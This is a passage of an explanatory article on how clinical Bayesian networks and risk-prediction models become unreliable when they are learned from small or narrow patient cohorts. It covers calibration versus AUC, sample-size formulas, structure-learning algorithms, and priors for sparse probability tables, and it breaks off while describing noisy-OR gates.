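# Reliability of clinical recommendation models learned from small and narrow patient groups

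## What a clinical Bayesian network does and what can make it unreliable

A clinical prediction model uses what doctors already know about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will later suffer an outcome such as death or the spread of a cancer. The predicted outcome is called the event. Researchers fit the model to the records of a group of past patients (the cohort) and apply it to new ones. These models range from simple scoring sheets to neural networks. A Bayesian network is a model that represents variables as nodes and direct dependencies as arrows, and stores a table of probabilities for each node.

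Researchers have built many Bayesian networks for medicine. *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2020) covers 123 papers published between 2012 and 2018. Of the papers that stated where their probabilities came from, 85% took at least some of them from patient data. Only 5% of all the papers gave evidence that the network stayed accurate on data not used to build it. The reviewers found no evidence that any of the networks was in clinical use, though they acknowledge that company reports may contain evidence that journals do not.

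### Three nodes worked by hand

The example cohort is an invented group of 500 patients from one specialist hospital, 50 of whom had the event. Doctors recorded ten yes-or-no predictors for each patient. The numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two of the ten predictors, a symptom and a test, are enough to build a network in which the event is a disease. One arrow runs from the disease to the symptom and another from the disease to the test, which makes the disease the parent of both. Counting patients gives all the probabilities in the network.

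| Node | Value of the parent | Patients with "yes" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | (no parent) | 50 of 500 | 10% |
| Symptom | disease present | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Symptom | disease absent | 90 of 450 | 20% |
| Positive test | disease present | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Positive test | disease absent | 45 of 450 | 10% |

The two symptom rows form the symptom node's conditional probability table. Such a table has one row for every combination of values the node's parents can take, so a node with three yes-or-no parents has eight rows.

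The arrows determine how the tables combine. Heckerman's *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020) gives the general rule, in which the probability of any complete set of values is a product with one factor per node:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the small network, the joint probability is P(disease) × P(symptom | disease) × P(test | disease). Factoring it this way reduces the number of probabilities needed, and the reduction grows quickly as variables are added. An unrestricted table for the event and all ten predictors needs 2,047 separate probabilities, because eleven yes-or-no variables have 2,048 combinations and their probabilities sum to 1. A network in which the event is the only parent of each predictor needs 21.

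Suppose a patient has the symptom but has not had the test. The probability of having both the disease and the symptom is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and the probability of having the symptom without the disease is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The patient belongs to one of these two groups, so the probability that they have the disease is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. The missing test result does not change this calculation, because the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1 in both groups.

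Then the test comes back positive. Multiplying each product by the probability of a positive result gives 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048 for disease and 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018 for no disease. The probability of disease rises to 0.048 / 0.066, or about 73%. A negative test would have lowered it to about 7%.

This is called updating on evidence, and it uses Bayes' theorem. It can run against the arrows, from a finding back to its cause, as it did here, or along them. In an example from Kyrimi and colleagues, learning that a patient smokes raises the probability of lung cancer from 6.4% to 10%, which in turn raises the probability of a positive X-ray from 15.4% to 18.5%. A network can update on whichever findings are available and revise the answer as more come in. RealMAI's *Bayesian Networks*, a short introduction from a research group at Queen Mary University of London, gives this as one reason the method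 is popular in medicine, where doctors routinely act on a partial observation (a record in which some of the relevant variables are unknown).

Missing arrows matter as much as those in the diagram. With no arrow between symptom and test, the diagram implies that the two are unrelated among patients who all have the disease or all lack it. Suppose instead that some harmless inflammation causes both the symptom and false positive tests. Of the 90 healthy patients with the symptom, 27 might then test positive, where the network predicts 9. The true probability of disease given both findings would be 24 in 51, or 47%, but the network would still return 73%, even though every row in the table above would be correct.

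### Ranking patients correctly and getting the risks wrong

Researchers usually first judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

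Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

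Ten invented patients, two of whom had the event, show how far ranking and calibration can come apart.

| Patients | Event | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | no | 70% | 15% |
| 5 and 6 | no | 60% | 10% |
| 7 and 8 | no | 50% | 6% |
| 9 and 10 | no | 40% | 4% |
| Average risk | 20% had the event | 61% | 20% |
| AUC | | 1 | 1 |
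| Brier score | | 0.257 | 0.033 |

Both models put the two patients with the event at the top, so both have an AUC of 1. Model A nevertheless predicts about six events where there were two. Its Brier score is worse than that of a model which ranks nobody and simply gives all ten patients a risk of 20%, which would score 0.16. (Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration in a real study. Model B has the right average and that is all one can say for it.)

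AUC cannot detect the fault because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every risk from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, although even a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. The Brier score would change, but it has to be compared with a baseline because its value depends on how common the event is. In the example cohort, where one patient in ten has the event, a model that gives everyone a risk of 10% already scores 0.09. That score would be poor in this cohort but very good in a group where half the patients have the event.

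The difference affects treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a marginally higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham and sent nearly twice as many men for treatment because it overestimated their risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the performance measure that machine-learning studies across medicine most often omit.

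### Too few patients, or only some of the patients

A model can go wrong because its cohort was too small or because the cohort differed from the patients who come later. People often call both problems "limited data", but the remedy for one does not help with the other.

A sparse cohort has too few patients or events for the number of quantities the model has to estimate, so the estimates vary by chance. Suppose ten patients in the example cohort share a combination of findings and three of them had the disease, giving an estimated probability of 30%. Even if the true probability is 30%, a new sample of ten such patients would give an estimate of 10% or lower, or 50% or higher, about three times in ten. With ten times as many patients from the same hospital, about 100 would have that combination, and the estimate would nearly always fall between 20% and 40%. The same effect applies to whole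 models. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes how random samples from a single population yield different models, which differ more when the samples are smaller.

A narrow cohort covers only part of the population the model will serve, and its estimates are biased for everyone else, however many patients it includes. The example cohort comes from a specialist hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease. If the figure is 2% at a district hospital, and the symptom and the test behave the same way there, the correct probability of disease for a district patient with the symptom and a positive test is 0.0096 / (0.0096 + 0.0196), about 33%. The network gives 73%. Records of another 50,000 patients from the specialist hospital would reduce the uncertainty around that 73% to a point or two, but the estimate would be just as wrong for the district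 patient. This is a mild case because only the frequency of the disease has changed.

The example cohort is sparse and narrow at once, as many real ones are.

A larger cohort reduces the variation in a patient's estimated risk that comes from sparse data. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, using models that estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They fitted the same model to 100 random samples from one population and applied all 100 versions to the same 100 patients from Leuven. With 400 patients in each sample, the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. With 10,000 patients in each sample, the span shrank to 4 points.

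The team then also varied the modelling method, the way of measuring predictors and handling missing values, and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), producing 59,400 models for each sample size. The average span was 46 points with 400 patients and 39 points with 10,000. Average AUC stayed close to 0.92 throughout, so the usual summary of performance did not reveal how much the models disagreed. The 39 points should not be read as the effect of training on a narrow patient group, because the mix contained 33 modelling variants and only three hospitals, and the training patients were synthetic, generated from real records. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a large part of the uncertainty about an individual patient does not depend on sample size.

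Opinion surveys give a clearer example of narrowness because their results could be checked against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a graph. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by about 4 points. The Facebook survey's error arose partly because it had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, and did not correct for this.

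The survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that a large sample does not solve every problem but rejected the broader conclusions, arguing that the critics' framework does not account for errors other than sampling bias and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. The second objection applies fairly well to medicine. A cohort from one specialist hospital may be too narrow for a district hospital but adequate for next year's patients at the specialist hospital.

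### From a risk to an operation

A prediction such as "this patient has a 20% risk", however accurate, cannot justify a recommendation such as "operate" without further premises.

One premise is a value judgment about how the benefit B of operating on a patient who has the disease compares with the harm H of operating on one who does not. Operating is worthwhile when the risk p satisfies p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed H / B. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues report that 10% is a common recommendation for advanced surgery on a suspected ovarian cancer, but that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A patient with a 20% risk would get the advanced operation from a surgeon who uses 10% and a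 conservative one from a surgeon who uses 40%. The two surgeons agree on the risk but follow different policies, where a policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to an action.

The other premise concerns the effect of acting. B is a claim about what surgery does, but a network fitted to past records describes patients who received whatever care their doctors chose. Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thermometer. A high reading is evidence of fever, but rubbing the thermometer to raise the reading reveals nothing about the patient's temperature. A network can predict the effect of an intervention only if its arrows represent causes, and few of the networks in their review were meant to make such predictions.

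Confusing the two can do harm even when the predictions look accurate. Suppose a model predicts poor survival for a group of patients, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients die at about the predicted rate, and the model passes its calibration check. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy and show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment while making patients' outcomes worse.

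## Checking how much the cohort can support before fitting

An analyst can calculate whether a cohort is too sparse for a model before fitting it. The calculation requires the number of quantities the model will estimate, the frequency of the event, and a guess at how well the predictors will distinguish patients who have the event from those who don't. Researchers have developed this calculation most fully for logistic regression, which adds a weighted contribution from each predictor to get the log odds of the event. The results apply only partly to Bayesian networks, but they give a good first idea of what a cohort of 500 patients can support.

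### The shrinkage criterion

A model fitted to few patients picks up chance patterns. This overfitting makes its predictions for new patients too extreme, so high risks come out too high and low risks too low. The calibration slope measures this. It is the slope from a regression of actual outcomes on the model's predicted log odds in a large group of new patients. A slope of 1 means that the predictions have the right spread, and a lower slope means that they are too spread out. If two patients' predicted odds differ by a factor of ten, their actual odds differ by a factor of about eight when the slope is 0.9 and about five when it is 0.7.

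Richard Riley and colleagues published minimum sample-size criteria for prediction models in 2019. The cohort must be large enough to keep overfitting small, to keep the fit measured in the cohort close to the fit in new patients, and to estimate the overall risk precisely. Each criterion gives a minimum number of patients, and the cohort must meet the largest. The overall risk is rarely hard to estimate (500 patients are enough to estimate a risk of 10% to within 2.6 percentage points). The overfitting criterion usually gives the largest number, according to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025).

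Its derivation starts from an approximation for the expected slope S, also known as the shrinkage factor:

S ≈ 1 − P / χ²

Here P is the number of parameters, excluding the intercept, and χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the model fits the outcomes than one that gives everyone the same risk. A predictor unrelated to the outcome adds about 1 to χ² by chance, so P / χ² is roughly the share of the apparent fit due to chance.

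The Cox-Snell R² puts the same statistic on a scale that does not grow with the cohort: R² in the cohort = 1 − exp(−χ² / n). Turned round, this is χ² = −n ln(1 − R² in the cohort). Overfitting inflates that R², and the value to expect in new patients is smaller by the factor S. Writing R² for the value in new patients, the value in the cohort is R² / S. Substituting it into the first equation and solving for n gives

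n = P / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R² / S))

The usual target for S is 0.9, and P is 10 for the example cohort, so only R² is missing. For a yes-or-no outcome, the maximum Cox-Snell R² is below 1 and depends on how common the event is. At 10%, the maximum is 1 − (0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9)² = 0.478. An analyst with no earlier model can assume 15% of the maximum, which makes R² 0.0717. Then n = 10 / (0.1 × 0.0830), or about 1,205 patients. The example cohort has only 500, enough for about four parameters at the same target. Fitting all ten would give an expected slope of 0.79.

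P is the number of parameters, not predictors, so an age variable with seven bands adds six to it. P also covers every candidate the analyst considers, so if the analyst screens ten predictors on the data and keeps the best four, P still includes the parameters for all ten.

The answer depends heavily on the guess about predictive strength. Pavlou and colleagues give these figures for ten predictors and a 10% event rate:

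| Assumed AUC | Patients by the formula | Median slope at that size | Patients after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,880 | 0.90 | 2,070 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 | 0.89 | 1,350 |
| 0.80 | 760 | 0.87 | 960 |
| 0.85 | 520 | 0.85 | 740 |
| 0.90 | 360 | 0.80 | 590 |

The 15% assumption corresponds to an AUC just under 0.75. Assuming 0.85 instead would make 500 patients look nearly enough, but it would be wrong to choose the AUC to get that result. The formula is also biased for strong models, because its approximation works only when predicted risks do not vary too widely between patients. Pavlou and colleagues correct for this by putting a lower AUC into the same formula. In their table, the formula's answer ranges from 19 events per predictor at the top to fewer than 4 at the bottom, which is evidence against any flat rule such as ten events per predictor.

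The required sample size rises quickly as the outcome becomes rarer. *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction* (2024) used the criteria to plan a model of bloodstream infections from catheters, with 21 parameters and an assumed AUC of 0.75. A logistic model needed at least 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14% of them led to infection, and at least 16,621 if 1.31% did. Either sample would include about 220 infections.

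### Meeting the target only on average

A slope of 0.9 is an average over all the cohorts an analyst might have drawn, so the slope from any single cohort can differ from it. Pavlou and colleagues simulated thousands of cohorts of the recommended size, with an AUC of 0.7 and a 10% event rate. The slope fell between 0.85 and 1.15 in about 73% of the cohorts with 12 predictors and 54% of those with four.

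It seems odd that the smaller model should be the less dependable one. Their approximation for the variance of the slope explains it:

Var(slope) ≈ S² / (2φ(1 − φ) n z²) + 2S² / (n − 2)

φ is the event rate and z is the standard normal quantile that corresponds to the AUC. For a given average slope, the number of predictors does not appear. Only n does, and a model with few predictors has a low recommended n.

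This bears directly on the example cohort, where the criterion allowed four parameters. With S = 0.9, n = 500 and z = 0.62 (an AUC of 0.75 after correction), the standard deviation of the slope is about 0.16. Slopes from 0.6 to 1.2 are then all quite possible, and the chance of landing between 0.85 and 1.15 is about 56%. Keeping all ten predictors would be worse. In a simulation with 500 patients and an AUC of 0.7, the slope averaged 0.70 and fell in the acceptable range 12% of the time. (The table with this result does not give the number of predictors, but its values match those for ten elsewhere in the paper.)

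Pavlou and colleagues therefore propose choosing n so that the slope is acceptable with 80% probability. For four predictors, that takes 2.7 times as many patients as the standard calculation, while for 18 or more the two calculations roughly agree. They checked both on records of 16,679 heart valve operations, using 11 predictors of death in hospital. The standard calculation gave 2,250 patients and the new one 2,740, and repeated samples of those sizes produced about the results predicted.

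Shrinking the fitted weights towards zero only partly makes up for a small cohort. It brings the average slope close to 1, but the analyst has to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same few patients. In the simulations with six predictors, shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. Pavlou and colleagues recommend using shrinkage unless there are very few predictors, but planning the cohort size as if it were not available.

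### Allowing for missing values

All these figures assume complete records. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated cohorts in which between 10% and 60% of patients lacked at least one predictor value. The formula gave a minimum of 897 patients for their ten predictors and 20% event rate. A cohort of that size produced a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 in 53% of runs with complete data, but in fewer than 40% of runs when 40% to 60% of patients had missing values. When 60% had missing values, the cohort had to be twice as large to perform like a complete one, even with multiple imputation (filling each gap several times with plausible values).

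As a rough adjustment, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the minimum by the share of patients with complete records. If 30% of the example cohort had incomplete records, the minimum would rise from 1,205 to about 1,720. The rule seems conservative, since with 60% of records incomplete it gives a factor of 2.5, while a factor of 2 was enough in the simulation.

Some researchers prefer to simulate the planned study. The analyst specifies a plausible population and pattern of missing data, draws many artificial cohorts, runs the whole analysis on each, and tests every resulting model on a large artificial population. If too many models perform badly, the analyst enlarges the cohorts and repeats the process. In an example based on intensive-care records, with 21 parameters and 22% missing data, cohorts of 2,836 patients, the number given by the sample-size formula, produced median calibration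 slopes between 0.85 and 0.89, but the chance of a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 was below 45%. That chance was also below 45% with complete data, so the shortfall came mostly from ordinary variation between cohorts and only slightly from missing data.

### Patients per table row

A network stores table rows where a regression stores weights, and patients are spread very unevenly across those rows. For example, an event with four yes-or-no parents has a table of 16 rows, so 500 patients average about 31 per row. If each parent is present in 20% of patients, independently of the others, the patients are distributed across the rows as follows.

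| Parents present | Number of rows | Expected patients in each row |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 204.8 |
| one | 4 | 51.2 |
| two | 6 | 12.8 |
| three | 4 | 3.2 |
| all four | 1 | 0.8 |

Eleven of the 16 rows have an expected count below 13 patients. The last row has a 45% chance of being empty, and the cohort would need 6,250 patients for that row's expected count to reach ten. If the four parents are risk factors, that row covers the patients for whom a doctor would most want advice.

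Logistic regression needs fewer patients than an unrestricted table because it assumes that each predictor multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the values of the other predictors. A patient with one of the four findings therefore helps to estimate the risk for a patient with all four. In the table, only the patients in a row contribute to that row's estimated probability.

One could still try to apply Riley's formula to the table, since a full table with four yes-or-no parents is equivalent to a logistic regression with 15 weights, one for each predictor and each combination of predictors. With the same R² and P = 15, the formula gives about 1,807 patients. But in a cohort of that size, the expected number of patients in the rarest row would still be only three. The calibration slope would not necessarily reveal this, because it is calculated across all patients, and most of them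 belong to well-filled rows. P also does not account for the search for arrows if the analyst uses the same data for that. Pavlou and colleagues warn that sample sizes derived for regression do not apply directly to other model types such as random forests, and there is no reason to exempt networks.

The direction of the arrows also affects how many patients support each probability. When the event is the only parent of each of the ten predictors, the network has 21 probabilities, more than the 16 in the table above, but each is estimated from at least 50 patients. These larger counts come from assuming that no arrows run between the predictors.

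The simulation approach described by Martin and colleagues is a planning method that does suit networks. They say it works with any modelling strategy, though they demonstrate it on logistic regression. The analyst would write down a plausible network, generate cohorts from it, relearn the network from each cohort, and compare the answers with those of the original network. The comparison could cover the rare rows as well as the calibration slope. The weakness is that the analyst has to guess the true network first.

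### Patients needed to find the arrows

Learning the arrows from data requires even more patients. A common method scores each candidate diagram by its log-likelihood minus a penalty of ½ ln n for every probability in its tables, where n is the number of patients. The method keeps an arrow only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for the extra table rows it adds. With 500 patients, the penalty is 3.1 per probability.

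In the three-node network, for example, the harmless inflammation made 27 of the 90 healthy patients with the symptom test positive, where the network without an arrow from symptom to test predicted 9. Adding the arrow would require two more probabilities, for a penalty of 6.2, and improve the log-likelihood by 19.8, so the search would keep it. If the inflammation were milder and 14 of the 90 tested positive, with the total of 45 false positives unchanged, the improvement would be only 1.7 and the search would drop the arrow. The network would then still give a patient with the symptom and a positive test a 73% probability of disease, when the correct figure is 24 in 38, or 63%. With the same proportions, the improvement would exceed the penalty only from about 2,200 patients.

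In *On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct Structure*, Zuk, Margel and Domany (2006) simulated data from a network of four yes-or-no variables with four arrows. They compared its score with those of two wrong diagrams, one with no arrows and one with an extra arrow. Below about 2,000 cases, the empty diagram was the more likely of the two to outscore the true one, and above that the diagram with the extra arrow was. In their theory, the chance of missing real arrows falls exponentially as cases are added, but the rate can be close to zero for weak arrows, so it can take many cases to see the drop. Practical programs may need more cases still, because the analysis assumes a search that scores every possible diagram. For a cohort of a few hundred, missing arrows are therefore the main worry, and a missing arrow can make a network count the same evidence twice.

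Ghoshal and Honorio (2016), in *Information-theoretic limits of Bayesian network structure learning*, prove that the fewest cases with which any method could succeed grows as k log m + k²/m, for m variables with at most k parents each. Extra variables therefore raise the minimum less than extra parents do. However, the result is useless for planning a particular study. For eleven variables and a smallest table entry of 5%, their general bound rules out only cohorts of less than one patient. The bound also gives only the sizes at which learning must fail, and larger cohorts may still be too small.

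Kitson and Constantinou (2019), in *Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data*, ran several structure-learning programs on records of 259,627 Indian children, with 28 variables related to diarrhoea, and on random subsamples of those records. Most programs needed somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 children before their diagrams became stable. Even on the full data, one program produced 31 arrows and another 111, and only 12 of these were the same in both. The number of records needed depends on the variables and how many values each can take, so 10,000 is not a general threshold, but a cohort of 500 is far below it.

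### When the cohort falls short

The easiest remedy is to use fewer predictors, chosen on medical grounds before anyone looks at the outcomes. For a regression on the example cohort, that means about four, with the wide spread already described. For a network, it means limiting the number of parents. With two parents, each present in 20% of patients, the rarest row of the event's table has an expected count of 20 patients. With three, the expected count is 4.

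An analyst can also combine several parents into one node. Kitson and Constantinou added such composite nodes to their network, including one that summarised three immunisation variables. Replacing the four parents in the example with a single count (none, one, or two or more present) gives the event's table three rows, with 205, 205 and 90 expected patients. However, the count treats the four findings as interchangeable, and only a clinician can judge whether that is acceptable.

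That already uses outside knowledge. Experts can also forbid or require arrows, supply prior estimates for table rows with few cases, or accept a restricted table such as the noisy-OR, which needs roughly one number per parent. Kitson and Constantinou found that constraints from experts made the programs' diagrams more alike. The gain may be limited, since Ghoshal and Honorio show that the required number of cases grows just as fast when each variable's layer is known and arrows run only from one layer to the next.

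Adding two more hospitals like the first would raise the example cohort to 1,500 patients, enough for ten regression parameters if the records are complete. Adding hospitals that see different patients would also make the cohort less narrow, but the analyst could then no longer assume that one set of probabilities holds in all of them. Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour models still disagreed widely with 10,000 patients each, which suggests that a large number of patients is not enough on its own.

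The remaining option is to delay building the model, which Martin and colleagues recommend when the required sample exceeds the available data and the analyst cannot simplify the model. If the specialist hospital in the example worked alone and kept all ten predictors, it would need 705 more complete records just to reach the formula's minimum.

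## Learning the network from few patients

Suppose the specialist hospital builds its network anyway, with data from its 500 patients. The analyst first decides which arrows the diagram contains and then estimates the table for each node. Software can do both from the records alone, but with so few patients the result depends heavily on the software's settings and on information from clinicians and earlier studies.

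### Searching for the arrows

Score-based programs search for the diagram with the highest score. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the penalised log-likelihood introduced with the sample-size calculations. With 500 patients, it subtracts 3.1 for each probability. The simplest search, hill climbing, starts with an empty diagram and tries every way of adding, removing or reversing a single arrow. It makes the change that improves the score most, then repeats until no change helps.

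For the three-node network of disease, symptom and test, the first round gives these results.

| Arrow added to the empty diagram | Gain in log-likelihood | Gain in score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| between disease and test | 56.6 | 53.5 |
| between disease and symptom | 16.7 | 13.6 |
| between symptom and test | 5.7 | 2.6 |

The program links disease and test in one round, and disease and symptom in the next. An arrow between symptom and test is then no longer worth adding. The two were related only because both depend on the disease, so the arrow would add a penalty without improving the log-likelihood.

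Hill climbing can get stuck at a diagram that no single change improves, even though several changes together would. Tabu search, a variant, accepts some changes that lower the score to get past such points. Neither search can determine the direction of every arrow, because an arrow from disease to test gets exactly the same score as one from test to disease. The program must still output one direction, and the direction it outputs sometimes depends on the order of the columns in the data file.

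The main alternative to BIC is the BDeu score (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). It is the probability of the records under a given diagram, averaged over all the values the tables might contain. The average requires a prior distribution for the tables, and the analyst chooses how much weight it gets.

Constraint-based programs use statistical tests instead of a score. The best known, PC, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if a test finds no significant dependence between the two variables, either among all patients or among patients who have the same values for some other variables. It then gives a direction to as many of the remaining lines as the test results allow.

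PC can also miss arrows when the cohort is small. In the three-node example with milder inflammation, the score-based search missed the arrow between symptom and test. A statistical test for dependence between the two, given the disease, has a p-value of about 0.17, so PC would also leave the arrow out at a threshold of 1%, a common default. PC would then treat the two findings as unrelated given the disease, although a p-value of 0.17 is not evidence that they are.

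### How accurate the learned diagrams are

Comparing such programs requires data from a network whose true arrows are known. Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, simulated data from six networks and ran 15 programs on samples of 100 to 1,000,000 cases. Some of the data were clean, and the rest had missing values, wrong values, merged categories or deleted variables, alone or in combination.

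They graded each diagram by its F1 score, which combines the share of true arrows the program found with the share of the arrows it drew that were true. A reversed arrow counts as half right, and a perfect diagram scores 1. For the four medical networks, the best program at each sample size had the following average F1 over clean and faulty data.

| Network | Nodes | True arrows | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
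|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (diagnosis at a clinic) | 8 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 46 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ForMed (reoffending by mentally ill prisoners) | 88 | 138 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Pathfinder (lymph-node disease) | 109 | 195 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the programs would perform, because an analyst with real patients cannot know which program will do best. On Alarm with 1,000 cases, the worst program scored 0.26.

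Hill climbing came first on the summary measure for limited data, narrowly ahead of tabu search. PC-Stable, a current version of PC, did clearly worse. An exact program that searches for the highest-scoring diagram of all was close to the top, but even when it finished its search, that diagram was only occasionally the most accurate one. A better score does not guarantee better arrows. (The comparison used each program's default settings, so it is partly a comparison of defaults. The exact program used BDeu and hill climbing used BIC.)

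When the data had all four kinds of fault at once, accuracy fell by 30% to 37% on average across programs and sample sizes. Missing and wrong values caused most of this drop. The missing values in the simulation were completely random, which is rarely true of hospital records.

When data were scarce, several programs erred mainly by drawing too few arrows. A popular measure, the structural Hamming distance, can hide this because it counts the changes needed to correct the diagram. If only 1% of pairs of variables are truly linked, an empty diagram is correct for 99% of pairs. Constantinou and colleagues found that the measure often contradicted F1 for this reason. A low distance in a published paper therefore means little unless the paper also reports how many true arrows the program found.

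### Resampling the patients and asking clinicians

Analysts often use the bootstrap to identify arrows that were only narrowly included, which a single learned diagram does not show. They draw 500 patients at random from the 500 in the cohort, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They learn a diagram from this new sample and repeat this several hundred times. The strength of an arrow is the share of diagrams that contain it, and analysts keep arrows above some threshold, such as 50% or 85%.

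In the three-node example with the stronger inflammation, the arrow from symptom to test would appear in nearly every diagram. With the milder inflammation, it would appear in roughly 7%. An arrow between two findings with no direct dependence would appear in about 4% on average, because chance patterns in the cohort carry over into the resamples. A low strength therefore cannot show whether a direct dependence is weak or absent. A high strength is better evidence that an arrow did not arise by chance. But all the resamples come from the same hospital, so an arrow that exists only because of how that hospital selects its patients can still have a strength of 100%.

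RFCI-BSC, one of the 15 programs compared, also resamples the patients, and it ranked near the bottom. This is a weak test of arrow strengths because the program uses its resamples to choose one diagram, and the ranking penalised its frequent failures to produce any diagram.

Clinicians can also draw the arrows themselves. Feelders and van der Gaag report in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints* that experts specify a diagram quite easily and reliably but have more trouble with the probabilities. They base this on experience of building networks, not on a comparison with known diagrams, so expert diagrams may be less reliable than they suggest. Still, an expert diagram is probably the better starting point for a cohort of 500, and the bootstrap can then be used to check it. For example, if the clinicians left out an arrow that appears in 90% of the resamples, they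 should be asked why.

### Estimating a row with three patients

Once the diagram is settled, each row of each table is estimated separately. Suppose three patients match one row of the event's table and all three had the event. The raw frequency is 100%, so the network would predict the event with certainty for every later patient with those findings. A row with no matching patients has no raw frequency.

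The usual remedy is to start from a prior distribution for the row's probability p. For a yes-or-no variable, the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, with a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If k of the n patients in the row had the event, the likelihood of those outcomes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). By Bayes' theorem, the updated distribution is proportional to the product of the two:

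p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is the usual estimate for the row:

estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b additional patients, a of whom had the event, and a + b is called its equivalent sample size. The Dirichlet distribution extends the method to variables with more than two values. Each value has its own prior count α. The estimated probability of a value is its α plus the number of patients in the row with that value, divided by the sum of the α's plus the total number of patients in the row.

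For the row with three patients, all with the event, the choice of prior makes an enormous difference.

| Prior | a | b | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (raw frequency) | | | 100% | |
| uniform | 1 | 1 | 80% | 40% to 99% |
| worth ten patients, centred on 10% | 1 | 9 | 31% | 10% to 57% |

The uniform prior makes every value of p equally likely in advance, so it is centred on 50%, but only 10% of patients in the example cohort have the event. The prior in the last line is centred on that 10%, though its weight of ten patients is a judgment. The next table keeps the centre at 10% and varies only the weight.

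| Weight of the prior, in patients | Estimate when 3 of 3 had the event | Estimate when 30 of 100 had the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 30% |
| 10 | 31% | 28% |
| 50 | 15% | 23% |

Only a very heavy prior changes the estimate much in the row with 100 patients, but the analyst's choice of prior weight largely determines the estimate in the row with three. The analyst should justify the weight before looking at the outcomes and report the network's output under a lighter and a heavier one.

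Software defaults can also mislead. BDeu divides a single equivalent sample size equally among the cells of a table, and four of the programs that Constantinou and colleagues tested set that size to 1. For an event with four yes-or-no parents, each of the 16 rows would then get a prior worth one-sixteenth of a patient. If the analyst used the same prior to fill the table, the estimate for the row with three patients would be 99%. Some methods report the most probable value of p instead of its mean. With a uniform prior, that value is the raw frequency, so the estimate would again be 100%.

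### Noisy-OR gates and the HEPAR II study

A prior supplements a sparse row with information from outside the cohort. A noisy-OR gate instead uses the other rows of the same table. It treats each parent as a cause that can produce the event by itself but sometimes fails to, and it assumes that the causes fail independently. The event is absent only if every cause that is present fails and nothing outside the diagram produces it:

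P(no event) = q₀ × (product of qⱼ over the parents that are present)

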